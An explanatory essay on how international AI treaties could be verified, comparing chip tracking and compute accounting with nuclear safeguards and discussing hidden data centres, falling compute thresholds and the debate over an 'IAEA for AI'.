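Even a laboratory that keeps evaluators out needs computers to train AI models. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months, so many proposals for AI treaties would have inspectors count the chips and check what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out one of the most detailed proposals, which is based on the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations.

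### Why chips

AI developers also need data, algorithms, engineers, electricity and sometimes water. Baker and colleagues compared these inputs by how specialised they are and how much space they occupy. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many uses besides AI. High-end AI chips have few other uses and fill large data centres, so inspectors could monitor them without intruding on much unrelated activity.

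| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by every route | Yes | Yes for training the largest models, but far fewer for running or modifying a copy |
| Hard to make | Yes | Yes, very few companies can do it |
| Conserved in processing | Yes | The chips are, but their computing time is not |
| Measurable by an outsider | Yes | Partly, since chips are countable but their work is hard to observe |

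Chips do best on the second property. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could therefore track new chips from a few factories.

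Conservation is more complicated because an owner can misuse chips without removing any. An owner who has 10,000 chips in January should still have 10,000 in December, and measurement error can't explain a missing one. But a chip can stay in its rack, behind an intact seal, and help train a forbidden model, in which case the owner has diverted computing time rather than hardware.

A treaty would therefore need one account for the chips and another for how their owners use them. Counting chips resembles checking a store of sealed plutonium cans, while accounting for their use is closer to accounting for material at a bulk-handling facility, because the verifier has to estimate quantities that nobody can count directly.

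Gaps in monitoring are also harder to make up for with chips than with plutonium. Inspectors who return to a plutonium store after a long absence can measure the plutonium again, but if the meters in a data centre fail for a month, no later measurement of the chips will show what they computed. Inspectors would have to rely on the owner's logs or on people who were there.

### An account of computing time

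The term compute accounting is older than the treaty proposals. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) used it for estimating how much computing a cloud customer consumes. Multiplying the computing power of the rented chips by the rental time gives a "compute budget", which is also the most computing that any single job of the customer's could have used. Baker and colleagues also compare this total with what the declared jobs should have needed.

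As an example, take a data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers often use as a common unit. At its peak an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations (additions or multiplications) per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²⁵ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra obligations. This data centre could reach the threshold in a month. Unlike a mass of plutonium, that figure depends on the type of arithmetic, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. In another calculation, Baker and colleagues use a peak speed almost twice as high for the same chip.

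The proposed check has four steps, each with a nuclear counterpart.

| Compute accounting | Nuclear accountancy |
|---|---|
| The company declares its chips and the jobs they ran | The operator keeps a ledger and the state reports to the IAEA |
| Sensors show how long the chips were active | Scales and analyses show how much material went in |
| The verifier re-runs random parts of the declared jobs | Inspectors measure a random sample of items |
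| The verifier subtracts the time those jobs needed from the total | The operator subtracts the physical inventory from the book inventory |

To measure the total, the verifier could put an electricity meter on each server's power supply and protect the meter with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors could read the meters on site while the owner watches, as the IAEA does with some of its equipment. The result is a total in chip-hours, such as 7.2 million for ten thousand chips running for 30 days.

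To check a declared training run, the verifier needs copies of the model from several stages of training, which companies already save. The verifier repeats the training between two of these copies, using the declared data and settings, and checks whether the result matches the later copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this takes much less computing than the original run.

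The IAEA's sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how much the verifier has to check. Suppose the company divides its run into 1,000 stretches and invents 100 of them. If repeating a false stretch always exposes it, the verifier has to check 23 at random for a 90% chance of catching the company. If only ten stretches are false, the verifier has to check 206 for the same chance.

Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Two runs of the same calculation can therefore give slightly different results even when nobody has cheated. Baker and colleagues examine this problem for inference, the use of a finished model, and think measures such as whole-number arithmetic could solve it.

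The verifier also has to handle a company's most valuable secrets, including the model itself, whereas a nuclear inspector can take a plutonium sample without learning how to run the plant. Re-running the work therefore requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### How much use could stay hidden

The last step converts declared work into time:

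chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak speed that it achieves, which can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to assume a high value. Otherwise a company that worked faster than expected could finish its declared job early and secretly use the chips for the remaining time.

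Suppose the company in the example uses all 7.2 million chip-hours on its declared run, at 40% utilisation. A verifier who assumes 50% would expect the run to take only 5.76 million, so the other 1.44 million, a fifth of the total, would look unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40% and the company secretly achieves 50%, the account balances even though the company uses a fifth of the chip-hours on another project, enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

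This error is systematic, so applying the same assumption every month would not average it out. It corresponds to sigma-MUF in a nuclear account, but nobody has decades of operating experience from which to estimate its size. The 40% and 50% figures are illustrative, but Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about 50%, so an error of several percentage points seems plausible. By comparison, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% at a reprocessing plant.

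They suggest comparing a company's efficiency with that of similar clusters, and even helping an inefficient company reach the assumed level. Such help could save the company money on electricity but would transfer technology to a potential rival.

Sensors could instead estimate the operations from the chips' power use, but the amount of work per unit of energy varies with the job, the cooling and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed changed by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

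Recomputation also complicates direct measurement. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The sensors register every operation, including the repeated ones, but the declaration counts only those the training method needs.

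If the verifier accepts recomputation as an explanation, another company could skip it and use the spare 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else. Baker and colleagues would limit the permitted ratio between the two counts. A treaty could even ban recomputation, but that would make training considerably less efficient. The power method suits inference better than training, because inference doesn't normally involve recomputation.

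The verifier could also compare a server's pattern of power use with the pattern the declared job should produce. A company might be able to imitate that pattern while doing other work, and researchers have not yet established how hard this would be.

Even a correct total can mislead if the company describes the work falsely. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes secure processors that would monitor AI chips, gives the example of a company that claims to use 80% of a data centre's computing for inference and 20% for training, but actually uses all of it for one large training run. A developer could also present successive parts of one run as unrelated runs. This resembles protracted diversion, and preventing it might require making developers wait months before using the results of one job in the next.

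Baker and colleagues believe that engineers could solve these problems, but expect that violators could still get around the technical checks until much more research is done. They also propose interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes, which need less preparation. For example, a company might have to send relevant employees on regular visits to the verifier's office, all of the same length, so that nobody could tell which of them had reported something. Whether this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, which outsiders cannot easily estimate.

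### Chips that nobody has declared

Compute accounting covers only the data centres a verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined what else a treaty would need. They divide the work into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules
- bringing every new chip into a monitored facility
- finding existing chips in hidden facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two solvable, at least technically. If monitoring fails at a known facility, its power can be cut, and if chip tracking fails, governments can halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Hidden facilities allow no such fallback, because inspectors can't shut down a facility they haven't found. As the computing needed for a violation shrinks, they expect detection to fail first.

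Their figures on existing chips come from the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. The facilities that Epoch AI identified contain only 15% of the chips, or about three million. Investigators could find a larger share, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources such as permits and satellite images.

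Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. If each was as powerful as an H100, a million chips could perform 10²⁷ operations in a month, a hundred times as many as the data centre in the example. As with plutonium at a large plant, a small percentage of the total can be many times the amount that matters.

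How easily an observer can spot a facility depends mostly on its cooling.

| H100-class chips | Power | Visible signs | Where else they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Almost anywhere |

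The 10,000 chips need only about 2,000 square metres of floor area. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, though this clue disappears at 1,000 chips.

Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres exceed 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power. Cryptocurrency mines are also hard to distinguish from AI data centres because they draw the same steady load.

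The estimate that satellites can identify data centres only above about 10 MW rests on a single open study by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study didn't test facilities whose owners were trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

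Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. One reason is distributed training, which lets chips in several places work on the same model. Ansari reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models. If it can, an owner could spread 10,000 chips over a hundred containers, and satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

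If chip tracking worked, inspectors would need to find hidden chips only once, when a treaty began, because new ones could no longer reach secret sites. The first inventory would pose the same difficulty as North Korea's opening declaration in 1992, because a government could leave out a million chips and its account could still balance every year afterwards. Unlike plutonium, which stays usable for decades, hidden chips wear out and become outdated. But each year without tracking adds new chips that inspectors would later have to trace.

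### A threshold that falls

Critics dispute the size of the 8 kg SQ for plutonium, but the amount physically needed for a weapon does not change over time. A state that needs 4 kg today will still need about 4 kg in three years.

The amount of computing needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers find better training methods. The rate is disputed, with estimates from 2025 putting the yearly reduction at a factor of about 3, about 6, or between 16 and 60. The following table applies these rates for three years to a capability that first required 10²⁵ operations.

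| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | H100-class chips needed for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | 370 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²² | 46 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2 or 3 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for a day and a half |

At the slowest rate, achieving the same capability after one year would take only a third of the original 10,000 chips, which is too few for satellites to detect reliably. If the SQ for plutonium shrank at the same rate, it would fall from 8 kg to about 300 g in three years.

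The last two rows are not a forecast, because a gain that large in one year may be impossible to repeat in the next two. But treaty drafters would have to choose a threshold without knowing which row was closest to the truth. Better chips make their task harder because a smaller building can then perform the same number of operations.

Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold, because the largest training runs have grown quickly and a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ operations. That would keep attention on the newest models, but regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering a particular dangerous capability.

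Existing treaty proposals differ widely in the limits they set. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, four would ban training runs outright above a specified size. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of 1,000, whereas critics of the plutonium SQ want to change it by a factor of eight at most. The proposal with the lowest limit would also require monitoring of any group of 16 H100s.

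Some methods avoid the threshold. A developer can train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute longer on each use, which adds nothing to the training total.

Copying a finished model bypasses the chip count. Modifying a copy typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original, according to research that Ansari cites. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that would take at most 100 H100s running for a month, few enough to fit in one container.

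Ansari also mentions that the largest models take up terabytes of storage, which may make theft somewhat easier to notice, though this helps only until the first copy gets out.

### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the compute accounting proposal's lead author, makes the case for the nuclear comparison. Baker reviewed the record of bans on spreading nuclear weapons, limits on the superpowers' arsenals, and nuclear test bans, and found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each kind. He argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control.

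Baker notes that each of these strong systems replaced a weaker one. Nuclear safeguards, for example, began with research reactors and expanded to all of a state's facilities. Governments could likewise start with limited checks on AI chips and add to them when the political will existed. By his rough estimate, chip inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less.

His evidence is better support for gradual expansion than for confidence in the result. The weaker nuclear system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, as in Iraq, and may have missed others that were never found. His argument covers only training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and he assumes that engineers will develop secure ways to inspect them.

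Ansari accepts that the comparison has merit but lists several differences. Chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. The nuclear system took decades to build, while AI develops much faster. He also reports a more radical objection from a critic named Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require controlling computing in general.

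Defenders answer that the target is advanced AI chips, not computing in general. These chips come from a few factories, and governments have already used that concentration to restrict exports. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect the supply chain to disperse in the coming years. This is a good reply to Mueller for new chips, but it doesn't cover chips that owners have already hidden, and it is weaker if ordinary computers become sufficient for dangerous work.

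The concentration of chip-making may also end before the verification technology is ready. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-based mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are among the least developed. Physical inspection is possible today, but tamper-resistant meters on the chips exist only as designs. By one estimate, such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, which means 2032 to 2034 if work starts in 2026. Ansari thinks the concentration could erode enough to matter by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are guesses, but they suggest that development needs to start soon.

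Governments would also have to declare where their large data centres are, which raises Iran's worry that an enemy could use the list to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both countries could retaliate against an attack, so the example offers little reassurance to a weaker state.

Baker and colleagues think a treaty with a fixed limit on computing probably can't prevent violations indefinitely, because chips and training methods keep improving. They see verification as a way to oversee the most capable models and give others time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. The falling threshold matters less for this purpose, because developers of the newest models still need enormous numbers of chips. By early 2025, the largest projects were already approaching hundreds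 of thousands.

The time gained would depend on how fast the requirement falls. Baker and colleagues mention that governments could slow the fall by restricting chip production and perhaps by limiting expensive experiments on new training methods. Restricting production would involve the same few factories as chip tracking. Limiting experiments would require inspectors to judge the purpose of research, and it would not stop cheap experiments.
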